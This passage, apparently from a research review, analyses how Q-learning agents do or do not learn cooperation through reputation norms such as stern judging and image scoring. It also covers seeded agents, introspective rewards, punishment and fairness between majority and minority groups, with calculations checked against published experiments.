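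On these numbers, discriminating seems worth trying, since an agent loses 0.5 if nobody else does it and gains 4 if everybody does. But a Q-learner builds its rule one state at a time, and it first learns that helping lowers its payoff by 1.

Anastassacos and colleagues also note that a learner estimates the value of its actions as if the other agents will keep behaving as they do now. Early in training, while behaviour is still volatile, that assumption makes defection look better, and each agent that defects makes the assumption more accurate.

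Stern judging also leaves the agents to work out which label to reward, because swapping "good" and "bad" in its definition gives the same norm. Agents could cooperate just as well by helping partners with bad labels and refusing those with good ones, in which case they would all keep bad labels. Early in training, some agents may tend to reward good labels while others tend to reward bad ones. Their effects then cancel out, so neither label brings an agent more cooperation than the other.

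### Whether the learner sees its own label

A learner can discover what its reputation is worth only if its state includes the right information. An agent that sees its own label and its partner's has separate Q-table entries for when its own label is good and when it is bad. In a population of discriminators with good labels, at b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, it can learn that helping a good partner is worth 3.95 more than refusing.

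Now suppose the agent sees only its partner's label. Its next state is the label of its next partner, which does not depend on what it does now. Its table has a single value V for meeting a good partner, whether its own label is good or bad. While its own label is good, it earns 4 in a round by helping and 5 by refusing, so its estimates are

helping: 4 + 0.99 × V

refusing: 5 + 0.99 × V

The term for the future is the same in both lines, so refusing is better by exactly 1, the cost of helping. A bad label lowers the agent's rewards, but the update cannot attribute that loss to the earlier refusal. By Geng and colleagues' criterion, such learners cannot settle on a preference for discriminating, however large b is and however much weight they give to future rewards.

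These learners might still cooperate for long periods. After an agent switches to refusing, its rewards drop, which lowers its estimated value for refusing. Because it seldom helps, its estimated value for helping stays near the old, higher level, and it may switch back to helping. Geng and colleagues describe a similar effect in one-shot games without labels, where an out-of-date estimate keeps learners cooperating.

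Anastassacos and colleagues do not make clear whether an agent's state includes its own label or only its partner's. In describing the learning algorithm, they say that states correspond to opponents' reputations. Elsewhere they say that an agent's decision depends on both labels, and they translate what the agents learned into the sixteen action rules that cover all four combinations of labels. The rules they discuss by name are unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation, the discriminator and its mirror image, which helps only partners with bad labels. All four ignore the agent's own label, and they are the only rules that an agent seeing just its partner's label could follow. The reported behaviour is therefore compatible with either state.

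If the agents saw only their partner's label, that alone would seriously hinder stable cooperation, but if they saw both labels, the failure must have another cause. The 40% cooperation at b = 10 doesn't show which labels they saw, because out-of-date estimates could produce some cooperation even if agents couldn't see their own label.

Adding information also has a drawback, since a larger table takes more experience to fill. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied learners on a grid who saw how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours and fell as the number rose towards twelve. The game had no reputations, and adding neighbours also gave each learner more opponents, so the result is only a loose guide here. A learner that also sees its own label has four states instead of two, which is still a very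 small table.

### Five hundred learners and five norms

Chiva Gil (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a three-page paper that describes a doctoral project and presents its results as preliminary. In the main experiment, 500 Q-learners meet at random and play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each sees its own label and its partner's, and a central system assigns new labels according to a fixed norm.

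The agents learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, and adopted discriminating strategies. The population collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring, shunning and the norm that labels everyone bad. Chiva Gil notes that these results match the predictions of evolutionary models.

The all-bad norm is an important control because its labels are uninformative. If the agents had been cooperating because of out-of-date estimates, they could have done so under this norm too. They defected instead, so their cooperation under stern judging and simple standing very probably depended on reputation.

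Geng and colleagues' learners reached the discriminator strategy under image scoring, but they had no choice about how to treat bad partners. Chiva Gil describes no such restriction, and cooperation collapsed in that experiment. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the theoretical objection that image scoring gives an agent no reason to refuse bad partners.

The norms may also differ for learners because good labels are more common under some than others. An agent can only learn what a good label is worth if it sometimes has one, and can only learn how to treat good partners if it meets some. The table shows the calculated long-run share of good labels, first if all agents act at random and then if all defect except for 10% random exploration, assuming no labelling mistakes.

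| Norm | Good labels, random behaviour | Good labels, near-universal defection | Outcome in Chiva Gil's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | cooperation |
| Simple standing | 67% | 51% | cooperation |
| Image scoring | 50% | 5% | defection |
| Shunning | 0% | 0% | defection |
| All bad | 0% | 0% | defection |

Under shunning, an agent gets a good label only by helping a partner who already has one. If agents act at random, the share of good labels halves every round, so good partners almost disappear before agents have learned how to treat them. Under image scoring, good labels become scarce once defection spreads. Under stern judging and simple standing, about half of the labels stay good even among defectors, because refusing to help a bad partner earns a good label. Learners therefore keep gaining experience in all four states, although the labels are little guide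 to who is cooperative.

### Reaching the tipping point

Chiva Gil found tipping points under both successful norms. Discriminating and defecting strategies compete at first, and once a critical mass of agents discriminates, the whole population moves quickly to cooperation. Whether that happens depends largely on how the agents learn before defectors take over, since defecting brings an immediate reward while the benefits of a good reputation come later.

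Populations tipped with fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing. The calculation for two fixed rules cannot explain this, because discriminators and defectors get the same labels under both norms. The norms differ only in how they label agents that help bad partners, so the difference must come from agents that sometimes do this, either because they are exploring or because they have not yet learned to refuse. Only stern judging labels them bad for it, which gives them a stronger reason to start discriminating and may explain the smaller critical mass.

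Chiva Gil also compared four ways of updating the table under stern judging, at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8:

- Online Q-learning corrects an estimate after each interaction.
- Online SARSA does the same, but values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there, including random ones, whereas Q-learning uses the best action available.
- Average-batch Q-learning collects a set of interactions and corrects each entry once, using the average error.
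- Sequential-batch Q-learning works through the collected interactions one at a time, so an entry that appears often moves further.

Randomness in the updates helped populations reach cooperation. It also helped to make the size of a correction depend on how often the agent had visited that state and taken that action, as sequential-batch Q-learning does.

Geng and colleagues' analysis of the stag hunt shows that randomness can help learners escape mutual defection. The chance of escape falls exponentially as the batch size divided by the learning rate increases. Randomness can also take learners out of cooperation, but this happens less often if cooperation is the less risky choice. In Geng and colleagues' example, the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The exponent for leaving cooperation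 is 64 times the exponent for leaving defection, so learners escape from defection far more easily than they fall back into it.

The benefit of visit-dependent updates is harder to interpret. With 10% exploration, an agent takes its preferred action 19 times as often as the other, so under sequential-batch updates the estimate for the preferred action changes much more. The estimate for the other action can then go out of date, which might account for some of the cooperation seen with those updates. Running each of the four update rules under the all-bad norm as well would show how much of the cooperation this explains.

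### Why the two experiments disagree

Chiva Gil argues that the learning algorithm and the state representation are crucial, and that reputation systems can support cooperation much better than earlier studies reported. The experiments support the claim about algorithms, since the update rules performed differently under the same norm. The paper reports no results comparing state representations, so the argument for including the agent's own label in the state relies on calculations like the one above.

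The update rule may not explain the gap between the two studies, though. Anastassacos and colleagues write their correction for one stored experience at a time. If their agents processed the memory this way, they used something close to sequential-batch Q-learning, which has a feature that Chiva Gil found helpful. If so, the more favourable update was not enough for ten agents at b = 5.

Population size is the most visible difference, but chance at the start should favour the smaller group. If every agent begins with a random preference in each state, a partner with either label has a one-in-four chance of favouring good labels, the same chance of favouring bad ones, and a one-in-two chance of treating them alike. In a group of ten, helping good partners gives an agent a net benefit at b = 5 if, among its nine partners, those favouring good labels outnumber those favouring bad ones by at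 least three. This happens about 12% of the time. In a group of 500, the surplus would have to be about 112 among 499 partners, which practically never happens.

A large population could help in another way, such as by giving each learner a steadier environment, since one partner's change of behaviour has little effect. Neither study reports training otherwise identical learners, without added help, in groups of different sizes.

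The constant 10% exploration rate in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment would not by itself make cooperation unstable, but it might make cooperation harder to reach. If the agents could see both labels and all of them discriminated, helping a good partner would still be worth about 3.5 more than refusing at b = 5. Geng and colleagues' agents, whose exploration fell from 100% to 1%, did reach the leading-eight action rules. However, they also had a higher learning rate and a higher discount factor, so the exploration schedule may not be the only reason they succeeded.

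Initial estimates can decide the outcome even without reputations. Geng and colleagues give a formula for two identical learners in a one-shot game. With b = 5, c = 1 and 10% exploration, it implies that the learners prefer cooperation 98.5% of the time if their initial estimates are high enough. If the estimates are low, the learners settle into defection. Anastassacos and colleagues do not list initial estimates among their settings. Initial labels could also matter, because stern judging treats the two labels symmetrically and something else has to lead the population to reward one of them. If everyone began with a good label, for instance, agents would have much more early experience with good partners than with bad ones.

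In both studies, a central source also gives agents public labels. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) write that a key difficulty in putting reputation systems into practice is assessing agents with only partial information.

The most direct test of the state's role would be to repeat the ten-agent experiment twice, once showing agents only their partner's label and once also showing them their own, with everything else unchanged. If the agents cooperated only when they saw both labels, the missing label would explain the 2021 failure, provided that the original agents did not see their own. If they defected in both versions, the next step would be to vary the starting estimates and the exploration schedule without changing the game or the norm.

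## Norms that judge group members and outsiders differently

The learners so far observed only a partner's label. Smit and Santos also let them observe the partner's group, and let the norm depend on it. They had online marketplaces in mind, where names and profile pictures appear beside ratings, and they cite a finding that Airbnb guests with distinctly African American names had a 12% lower acceptance rate.

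### Two groups under a pair of norms

The population has 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority. Membership never changes, and the groups differ only in size. Agents meet at random, so a majority agent meets an outsider about one time in ten and a minority agent about nine times in ten.

A donor sees its partner's label and whether they share a group, which gives four situations and 16 possible action rules. An observer then labels the donor, using a four-digit in-group norm for encounters within a group and a four-digit out-group norm for encounters between groups. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of norms. Each pair applies to both groups in the same way, so none explicitly favours the majority.

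Donors do not see their own label, but they can still learn what a good one is worth, because recipients credit what they receive to their last act as a donor, which is the act that set their current label. When a donor helps, the two agents update their tables as follows, with a learning rate of 0.1:

donor: Q ← 0.9Q − 0.1c

recipient: Q ← 0.9Q + 0.1b

If the donor refuses, both entries shrink by a tenth. Each entry is therefore a running average of the costs and donations that came with an act, with no discount factor. The exploration rate is also 0.1, and both kinds of error occur 1% of the time. Smit and Santos ran each norm pair 50 times, with 250,000 interactions per run, or about 5,000 turns as donor for each agent.

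Cooperation here is the probability that the donor helps in a randomly chosen interaction. Fairness is the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equal payoffs.

### Calculated and learned outcomes

Before training any learners, Smit and Santos combined the 256 norm pairs with every action rule for each group and checked which of the 65,536 combinations were stable. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can keep cooperating when the minority defects. This is because only a tenth of an agent's partners belong to the minority. When the majority defects, a minority agent's good label can bring help only from that tenth. Since the benefit of being helped is 5, the label is worth at most 0.5, less than the cost of helping, which is 1. A majority agent's good label is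 worth up to 4.5 even if the minority defects.

The table shows the results at b = 10 and c = 1. The calculated columns show the most cooperative stable outcome, and the learned columns show averages over the 50 runs.

| In-group norm | Out-group norm | Cooperation, calculated | Cooperation, learned | Fairness, calculated | Fairness, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 0.971 | 0.652 | 1.0 | 0.909 |
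| Stern judging | Simple standing | 0.971 | 0.610 | 1.0 | 0.541 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 0.965 | 0.718 | 0.981 | 0.727 |
| Stern judging | Image scoring | 0.875 | 0.599 | 0.871 | 0.541 |
| Simple standing | Stern judging | 0.971 | 0.132 | 1.0 | 0.747 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 0.971 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.741 |
| Simple standing | Shunning | 0.965 | 0.161 | 0.981 | 0.756 |
| Simple standing | Image scoring | 0.875 | 0.108 | 0.871 | 0.741 |
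| Shunning | Stern judging | 0.849 | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.609 |
| Shunning | Simple standing | 0.849 | 0.480 | 0.848 | 0.596 |
| Shunning | Shunning | 0.332 | 0.118 | 1.0 | 0.917 |
| Shunning | Image scoring | 0.766 | 0.456 | 0.748 | 0.502 |
| Image scoring | Any of the four | 0 | 0.09–0.11 | 1.0 | 0.71–0.74 |

Only stern judging in both positions produced substantial cooperation together with fairness above 0.9. Learners' cooperation averaged 0.652, well short of the calculated 0.971, although Smit and Santos conclude that norms like stern judging consistently bring learners close to the calculated levels. If every run ended either in full cooperation or at the roughly 10% seen under image scoring, an average of 0.652 would mean that seven or eight runs in ten reached full cooperation, after allowing for random exploration.

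When in-group encounters fall under image scoring, learned fairness averages only 0.71 to 0.74, even though hardly any agents cooperate and neither group gains much over the other. The measure divides the smaller payoff by the larger one, so chance differences in either direction pull it below 1, especially when payoffs are small and one group has five members. A value near 0.73 is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. Fairness can also be high when there is very little cooperation, as it is when shunning applies everywhere.

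The in-group norm matters most to the majority, because nine in ten of its encounters are with its own members, while the out-group norm matters most to the minority. Learned cooperation is 0.610 with stern judging within groups and simple standing between them. Swapping the two norms reduces it to 0.132, because the majority fails to cooperate, which leaves the minority little to gain from a good label.

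### How a minority gets nothing

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, single out stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. Learners under this pair of norms can reach fair cooperation, but they often end up in a state where only the majority benefits. The steps below show one way this can happen, using illustrative numbers calculated with b = 10, c = 1, 1% errors and no exploration.

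1. Early in training, majority agents happen to start helping insiders with bad labels and refusing those with good ones. Stern judging treats the two labels symmetrically, so it supports this convention as well as the usual one. An agent that helps a bad insider gets a bad label, and a bad label now attracts help.
2. Image scoring lacks this symmetry. A majority agent that helps an outsider gets a good label, so its own group will refuse it next time. It pays 1 and loses about 8.7 in expected help. It learns to refuse all outsiders.
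3. Minority agents get nothing from the majority whatever their label. A label could matter only among themselves, where it is worth slightly less than the cost of helping, so they learn to defect against everyone.
4. About 98% of the majority and 90% of the minority now have bad labels. Majority agents help the badly labelled members of their own group and refuse outsiders with the same label.
5. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a majority agent earns 7.9 on average and a minority agent earns 0. Fairness is 0, but 79% of all interactions still end in a donation, because 81% of them take place within the majority.

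Smit and Santos do not give this explanation, but they list the majority's rule here, helping only in-group members with bad labels, among the rules that learners often adopted.

If the majority happens to reward good labels instead, the same norm pair has nearly the opposite effect. Helping any outsider now protects a majority agent's good label, so the majority helps the minority regardless of how the minority behaves. Minority agents can defect against everyone and still earn 8.9, while majority agents earn 7.8. This is the outcome with a calculated fairness of 0.871. (The appendix prints the majority's in-group and out-group rules the other way round, but the paper's equations reproduce 0.875 and 0.871 only with the rules given here.)

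Suppose three-quarters of the runs reached cooperation, split evenly between these two outcomes, and the rest failed with fairness around 0.74. Average fairness would then be slightly above 0.5, close to the reported 0.541.

This symmetry also suggests why stern judging works best as both the in-group and the out-group norm. If the whole population rewards bad labels, helping a badly labelled outsider also earns a bad label, so the reversed convention includes the minority. Smit and Santos report that learners under stern judging tend towards either the discriminator or a rule they call pDisc, apparently its mirror image, and that both produce high cooperation. Simple standing, shunning and image scoring all change when the labels are swapped. If any of these is the out-group norm while stern judging is the in-group norm, a majority that rewards bad labels can exclude outsiders. The symmetry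 does not explain why fairness was higher with shunning as the out-group norm than with simple standing or image scoring.

### A minority that does better by defecting

In an earlier experiment, learners adopted the rules that let a minority free-ride. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2023) used shunning within groups and image scoring between them, with b = 8. The majority quickly learned to help only where helping earned a good label, which meant helping good insiders and all outsiders. Minority agents learned to defect in every situation.

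Smit and Santos describe the minority as unable to learn to cooperate, but defecting was its best response given the payoffs. With a 1% error rate and no exploration, majority agents would earn about 5.2 under these rules and minority agents about 7.1. The fairness ratio would be 0.72, but it would not show which group earned more.

Group-blind norms can also produce unequal outcomes. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit (2024) notes that norms with fair calculated outcomes can lead learners to cooperate only within their own group, depending on the initial conditions. One possible reason is that learners have too little experience with outsiders who have good labels. Suppose stern judging applies everywhere, the majority helps only good insiders, and the minority always defects. A majority agent could earn more by also helping outsiders with good labels,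 but only about 12% of the minority would have one. The agent would meet such an outsider roughly 60 times in a run and try helping only a handful of times. Minority agents would have no reason to earn good labels, since the majority would not help them either way.

The 2023 experiment shows a milder version of this delay. Even under norms that did not depend on group membership, majority agents were sometimes slower to learn to cooperate with outsiders than with insiders because they met outsiders less often.

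### Why lenient norms failed in one experiment and worked in another

The 2024 table shows almost no cooperation under simple standing, although the norm's calculated outcome is as good as that of stern judging. Learners did cooperate under simple standing in both the 2023 experiment and Chiva Gil's experiment with 500 learners.

The learning rate may account for part of the difference. When a 2024 learner in a cooperative population meets a partner with a bad label, its running averages under stern judging are about 5 for refusing and −0.5 for helping. Under simple standing, both actions earn a good label, so the averages are 5 and 4.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, random variation in who donates and who receives makes each average fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.2. That is small compared with the gap of 5.5 under stern judging, but more than twice the gap of 0.5 under simple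 standing. Learners under simple standing will therefore often help bad partners by mistake, which weakens the penalty for defecting.

The 2023 learners had a learning rate of 0.01, which reduces the fluctuation to about 0.3 at b = 8. They also had 12.5 million interactions instead of 250,000, and their estimates started around 8, higher than either action could sustain, which encouraged them to try both. Any of these settings could have helped. Repeating the 2024 experiment with only the learning rate changed would separate its effect from the others. Until then, the finding that learners need a strict norm applies to fast, noisy learning and may not hold more generally.

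The settings made a similar difference when the norm was image scoring within groups and shunning between them. The stability calculation predicts no cooperation, and cooperation among the 2024 learners reached 0.106. Among the 2023 learners, cooperation lasted. About half the majority group learned to discriminate by label among both insiders and outsiders, and the other half helped all insiders and refused only outsiders with bad labels. Smit and Santos note that their stability analysis could not have found this mixture, because it assumes that everyone in a group follows the same rule.

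Starting estimates also affected cooperation in the 2024 study. When the ratio of benefit to cost was lower, learners under stern judging were less likely to reach cooperation, and their success depended heavily on how many started with estimates that favoured group-blind discrimination.

### Given norms and fixed groups

The designers impose the norm, so they can isolate its effect by changing one half of a norm pair, keeping the agents and payoffs the same, and observing which group gains. These experiments cannot show whether a population would adopt a biased norm by itself, or whether a minority would accept one that left it with nothing. Every agent sees the same labels, so the two groups never disagree about who is good. Agents also meet at random. If minority agents met each other more often, a good label within their group would be worth more, and cooperation among them might be profitable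 even if the majority defected.

*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) is a theoretical analysis, without Q-learners, in which group impressions arise from how agents behave instead of from fixed labels that the designer assigns.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) finds that agents run by language models favour their own group after seeing it favour itself, and favour the other group after seeing their own group do so. When they can keep track of individuals, they side with a generous outsider over a stingy insider, so individual reputation overrides group membership. In contrast, a Q-learner in the majority can learn to refuse every outsider, whatever the outsider's label.

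## Added aids to cooperation: seeded partners, changed rewards, punishment and partner choice

Without added help, ten Q-learners under stern judging mostly ended up defecting at b = 5. To get learners to cooperate, researchers have added agents that follow a fixed rule, changed what the learners are rewarded for, and let agents fine one another or choose their partners. Only some of these aids rely on reputation to sustain cooperation, while the others can make cooperating more rewarding than defecting even if no agent acts on the reputation labels.

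### Seeded discriminators

Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of their ten learners with seeded agents that always discriminate. They kept b = 5, stern judging and the same learning settings, and ran each experiment for 50,000 episodes. Cooperation rose sharply once seeded agents made up about 20% of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes.

A short calculation shows why two seeds in ten make such a difference. Suppose the other eight agents all defect. Only the two seeds among a learner's nine possible partners then reward a good label, which at γ = 0.99 is worth

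0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.10

so helping good partners, at a cost of 1, yields 0.10 more than refusing them, even though no other learner does it. With one seed, the good label is worth only 0.55, and defection is still the best response. Two seeds therefore remove universal defection as an equilibrium for learners that can see both labels. The margin of 0.10 is small, but each learner that starts to discriminate raises the value of a good label to the others by about 0.5. In a large population, the break-even share of seeds is c/(γb), or 20.2%, which is close to the share that Anastassacos and colleagues found.

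Seeds also determine which label the learners should reward. Suppose each learner starts with a random preference for how to treat each label. Without seeds, a learner would gain from helping good partners in about 12% of cases, and from helping bad partners equally often. With two seeds, it would gain from helping good partners in about 60% of cases and from helping bad partners in less than 1%. In the experiment, learners alongside seeds came to help good partners and refuse bad ones, and the opposite rule of helping only bad partners had disappeared by the end. The learners also did not come to help everyone, because stern judging penalises helping bad partners.

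Cooperation obtained this way depends on reputation, because seeded agents give nothing to an agent with a bad label. Anastassacos and colleagues also ran seeded populations under the norm that labels everyone bad, and concluded that seeding helps when an effective norm is in place. This control is fairly weak, because discriminators help no one when everyone is labeled bad. Seeding unconditional cooperators under stern judging would better test whether learners respond to conditional help or just to having generous partners.

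The result also suggests that the original learners could see their own labels as well as their partners'. If they had seen only their partner's label, no number of seeds would have made helping the better choice. Out-of-date estimates could still have produced spells of cooperation, but a sharp change near the calculated threshold, with learners settling on the discriminator, is easier to explain if they saw both labels. If they did, their failure without seeds was not due to a missing label.

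The drawback is that the designer has to control a fifth of the population. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that this may take few resources when the seeds are software bots but be impractical when they have to be physically present.

### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

Their other aid leaves the population alone and changes the reward. Under what they call introspection, each agent receives

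R = αU + (1 − α)S

where U is its payoff in the real encounter and S is the payoff it would get from playing against itself. The agent's current label is an input to this imagined encounter, so the natural reading is that both sides carry it. The imagined encounter doesn't change any labels. With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator with a good label would cooperate with its copy and get S = 4. With a bad label it would refuse its copy and get S = 0. An unconditional defector gets S = 0 with either label.

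A discriminator therefore has a reason to keep its good label even if every other agent ignores it. Let w be the weight on S. In a population of defectors, helping a good partner lowers the agent's reward by 1 − w in the current encounter and raises S from 0 to 4 in the next one, which adds a discounted reward of 0.99 × 4w. The gain exceeds the loss once w is above about 0.2.

The paper is inconsistent about which end of the scale means more introspection. By the formula, α = 1 leaves only the real payoff, so there is no introspection. Yet Anastassacos and colleagues call α the level of introspection, and explain that at α = 1 the imagined encounter overwhelms the real reward and cooperation is close to 50%. Their description probably matches the plotted results better, because learners without introspection barely cooperated at b = 5. They also give the best level as 0.8 in one place and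 0.6 in another. If α = 0.6, then w is 0.4 by the formula and 0.6 by their description, both well above 0.2.

Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. At the best level, almost 90% of the learned strategies depended on labels, so most agents had learned to cooperate with somebody, though many had not learned to cooperate with each other.

### One label with two meanings

Under stern judging, a population can cooperate fully whether everyone is labelled good or everyone is labelled bad. The table compares a population of discriminators with one in which everyone follows the mirror rule, coded 1010.

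| | Discriminators (0101) | Mirror rule (1010) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual label | good | bad |
| Two agents with the usual label meet | both help and both stay good | both help and both stay bad |
| Payoffs in that encounter | 4 each | 4 each |
| An agent labelled good or bad by mistake meets one with the usual label | it helps, its partner refuses, and both end up good | it helps, its partner refuses, and both end up bad |
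| Payoffs in that encounter | −1 for the mislabelled agent, 5 for its partner | −1 for the mislabelled agent, 5 for its partner |

Discriminators and agents following the mirror rule each cooperate fully among themselves and correct a labelling mistake after one encounter. When the two mix, each agent helps only its own kind. A discriminator sees a mirror-rule agent's bad label and refuses to help, which keeps the discriminator's own label good. The mirror-rule agent sees the discriminator's good label and also refuses, which keeps its own label bad. If ten agents split five and five, only 44% of possible pairs cooperate. A split of seven and three gives 53%, and a split of nine and one gives 80%.

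Defectors also do well in a divided population. A defector's label switches between good and bad depending on whom it last refused, so it gets help from both camps. In a large, evenly split population, an agent in either camp earns 2 per round on average and a defector earns 2.5. Once the larger camp exceeds 60% of the population, its members earn more than a defector would. This may explain why Anastassacos and colleagues found that a split over the two rules occasionally allowed unconditional defection to emerge.

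Introspection offsets the advantage of defecting, because agents in either camp would cooperate with their own copies and a defector would not. At w = 0.4, agents in two equal camps receive 2.8 per round and a defector receives 1.5. But both camps get the same bonus, so it gives agents no reason to switch camps.

Introspection can even keep a minority from switching. Suppose 70% of an agent's partners discriminate and 30% follow the mirror rule, as the agent does. On real payoffs alone, the agent would gain about 1 by helping a good partner once, because the good label it earned would attract help from 70% of its next partners instead of 30%. With introspection, the agent also considers how its own copy would treat it. The copy refuses anyone with a good label, so S would drop from 4 to 0 for that encounter. The gain of 1 becomes a loss of about 1 at w = 0.4 and about 2 at w = 0.6.

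Adding a few seeds to introspection is enough to resolve this. Anastassacos and colleagues report at least 90% cooperation with 5% seeds and α = 0.6. Without introspection, seeds have to make up about a fifth of the population to make helping worthwhile. Introspection already makes it worthwhile, so the seeds only have to steer learners towards one label before two camps form.

The cooperation that introspection produces is only partly reputational. Agents use labels to decide whom to help, and an agent with a good label gets help from those that interpret it the same way. However, part of the incentive to keep a good label comes from the designer's bonus, which an agent would receive even if no third party rewarded it. One could test how much cooperation depends on the bonus by training agents with introspection and then continuing to train them without it.

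### Reputation inside the learning rule

In several studies from 2026, reputation affects how an agent learns instead of whom it helps. The agents are Q-learners with small tables, placed on a square grid. Each plays the same four neighbours repeatedly and takes one action towards all four at a time. It cannot help a reputable neighbour while refusing a disreputable one, so it cannot be a discriminator in the usual sense.

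The simplest way to change the rewards is to include reputation in them. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) make the reward a weighted combination of the game payoff and reputation, without changing the game or the network. A larger weight on reputation generally increased cooperation by consolidating clusters of cooperators, although the effect depended on the learning dynamics.

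Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, let reputation set how often an agent tries a random action. Each agent has a score between 0 and 100 that rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. Its exploration rate is

ε = ε₀ ^ (1 + tanh[η(own score − neighbours' average score)/100])

where ε₀ is the baseline rate and η controls how strongly the difference in scores matters. With ε₀ = 2% and η = 1, an agent 50 points below its neighbours explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above them explores about 0.3% of the time. Cooperation was higher with this rule than with a fixed rate. When Li and colleagues reversed it, so that reputable agents explored more, cooperation fell.

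Part of this effect needs no learning. Agents with low scores are mostly defectors, so half of their random actions replace a defection with cooperation. Agents with high scores are mostly cooperators, so their random actions can only reduce cooperation. Suppose half of the agents prefer to cooperate, half prefer to defect, and their scores differ from their neighbours' by 50 points. Moving exploration from cooperators to defectors then raises cooperation from 50% to about 53% before any agent's preferences change. The rest of the improvement must come from what agents learn from their random actions.

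In most of their simulations, Li and colleagues also include reputation in the reward. They found that the exploration rule still helps without it, so the two effects are separable. Including reputation can lead agents to cooperate with the wrong neighbours. In their game, two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets 1.5 from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. Reputation has 60% of the weight in the reward, and an agent's reputation ends up 4 points higher if it cooperates than if it defects. Those 4 points add 0.144 to the reward, while defecting adds 0.2 for each neighbour that cooperates. In the short run, cooperating therefore gives an agent a higher reward than defecting only when none of its neighbours cooperates.

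The grid settles into something like a checkerboard, with about 60% of agents cooperating. About 97% of a cooperator's neighbours are defectors, most of them with low scores. Cooperators get almost nothing in return, and the reputation term in their reward makes up the loss. This is close to the opposite of indirect reciprocity, even though reputable agents cooperate and disreputable ones defect. When reputation has 90% of the weight in the reward, cooperating is worthwhile whatever the neighbours do, and nearly everyone cooperates.

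Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation to decide how much an agent learns from its neighbours' results. Their game is a donation game in other notation, in which helping a neighbour costs t and gives it 1 + t. An agent's reward is

(1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

where r is the average reputation of its four neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperating lowers the agent's own average payoff by t and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + t)/4. Setting these against each other, Zhao and colleagues find that cooperation is locally favourable when

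r > 4t/(1 + 5t)

At t = 0.42, r has to exceed 0.54. If cooperators have the highest reputation and defectors the lowest, three of an agent's four neighbours have to be cooperators.

Simulated populations could reach full cooperation for t up to 0.42, where the benefit of helping is about 3.4 times its cost. At t = 0.47, with the same settings but different random starts, one population reached about 80% cooperation and another ended in complete defection. The outcome depended on whether a cluster of cooperators survived the early spread of defection and grew large enough to expand. These clusters give agents the reputable neighbours that the formula requires.

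Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. An agent's own reputation does not enter its reward, but the rule gives the agent a stake in its neighbours' payoffs, and a large enough stake makes cooperation worthwhile even without reputation labels. A run in which r has the same fixed value for every agent would separate the effect of reputation from the effect of this stake. A good reputation could still benefit an agent indirectly. Cooperating raises the agent's score, which gives each neighbour a slightly larger stake in the payoffs of those around it, including the agent. The agent would have trouble learning this connection, because its state records how many agents nearby cooperated but no reputations.

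### Punishment that pays the punisher

A discriminator punishes a bad partner by withholding help, so it keeps the payoff it would have given up by donating. A fine usually lowers the punisher's payoff as well as the target's. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested fines with deep reinforcement learning. Each of the five agents had up to three neural networks, one to choose a partner, one to play the prisoner's dilemma and one to decide whether to punish. Each network had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Pairs played ten rounds per episode for 2,000 episodes, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each experiment 20 times.

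Every agent had a public running score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected, as in image scoring. The score also rose by 2 when the agent punished a defector and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed both punishment and partner choice, all the agents ended up defecting, even though they could use scores and past moves to decide how to treat each other. Deep learners did no better here than learners that used small tables.

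Under direct punishment, an agent can fine the partner it has just played. Under third-party punishment, an outsider can fine one of the players. A fine cost the punisher 10 and the target 3, but an agent that fined a defector also received a payment. The size of that payment decided the outcome:

- With a payment of 7, fining a defector left the punisher 3 worse off. The agents did not learn to punish, and every population ended in defection.
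- With a payment of 12, fining a defector left the punisher 2 better off. Populations learned to cooperate under direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, with or without partner choice.

The smaller payment is the better test of reputation. An agent that fined defectors gained 2 points of score, which might have attracted more partners where agents could choose them. Dasgupta and Musolesi hoped the extra partners would make up for the loss of 3, but this did not happen. The cooperation they obtained with the larger payment depends on an outside source paying agents to enforce the rule.

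When agents that used direct punishment decided whether to cooperate, their playing network received only the two players' previous moves, because adding reputation scores had reduced cooperation in earlier trials. Any cooperation under direct punishment without partner choice therefore did not depend on reputation scores. With third-party punishment, giving the playing network the scores slowed learning at first but led to more cooperation later. Adding scores to the decision to punish led to defection under both kinds of punishment. One likely reason is that the reward depended on what the target had just done, so the target's longer record was a distraction.

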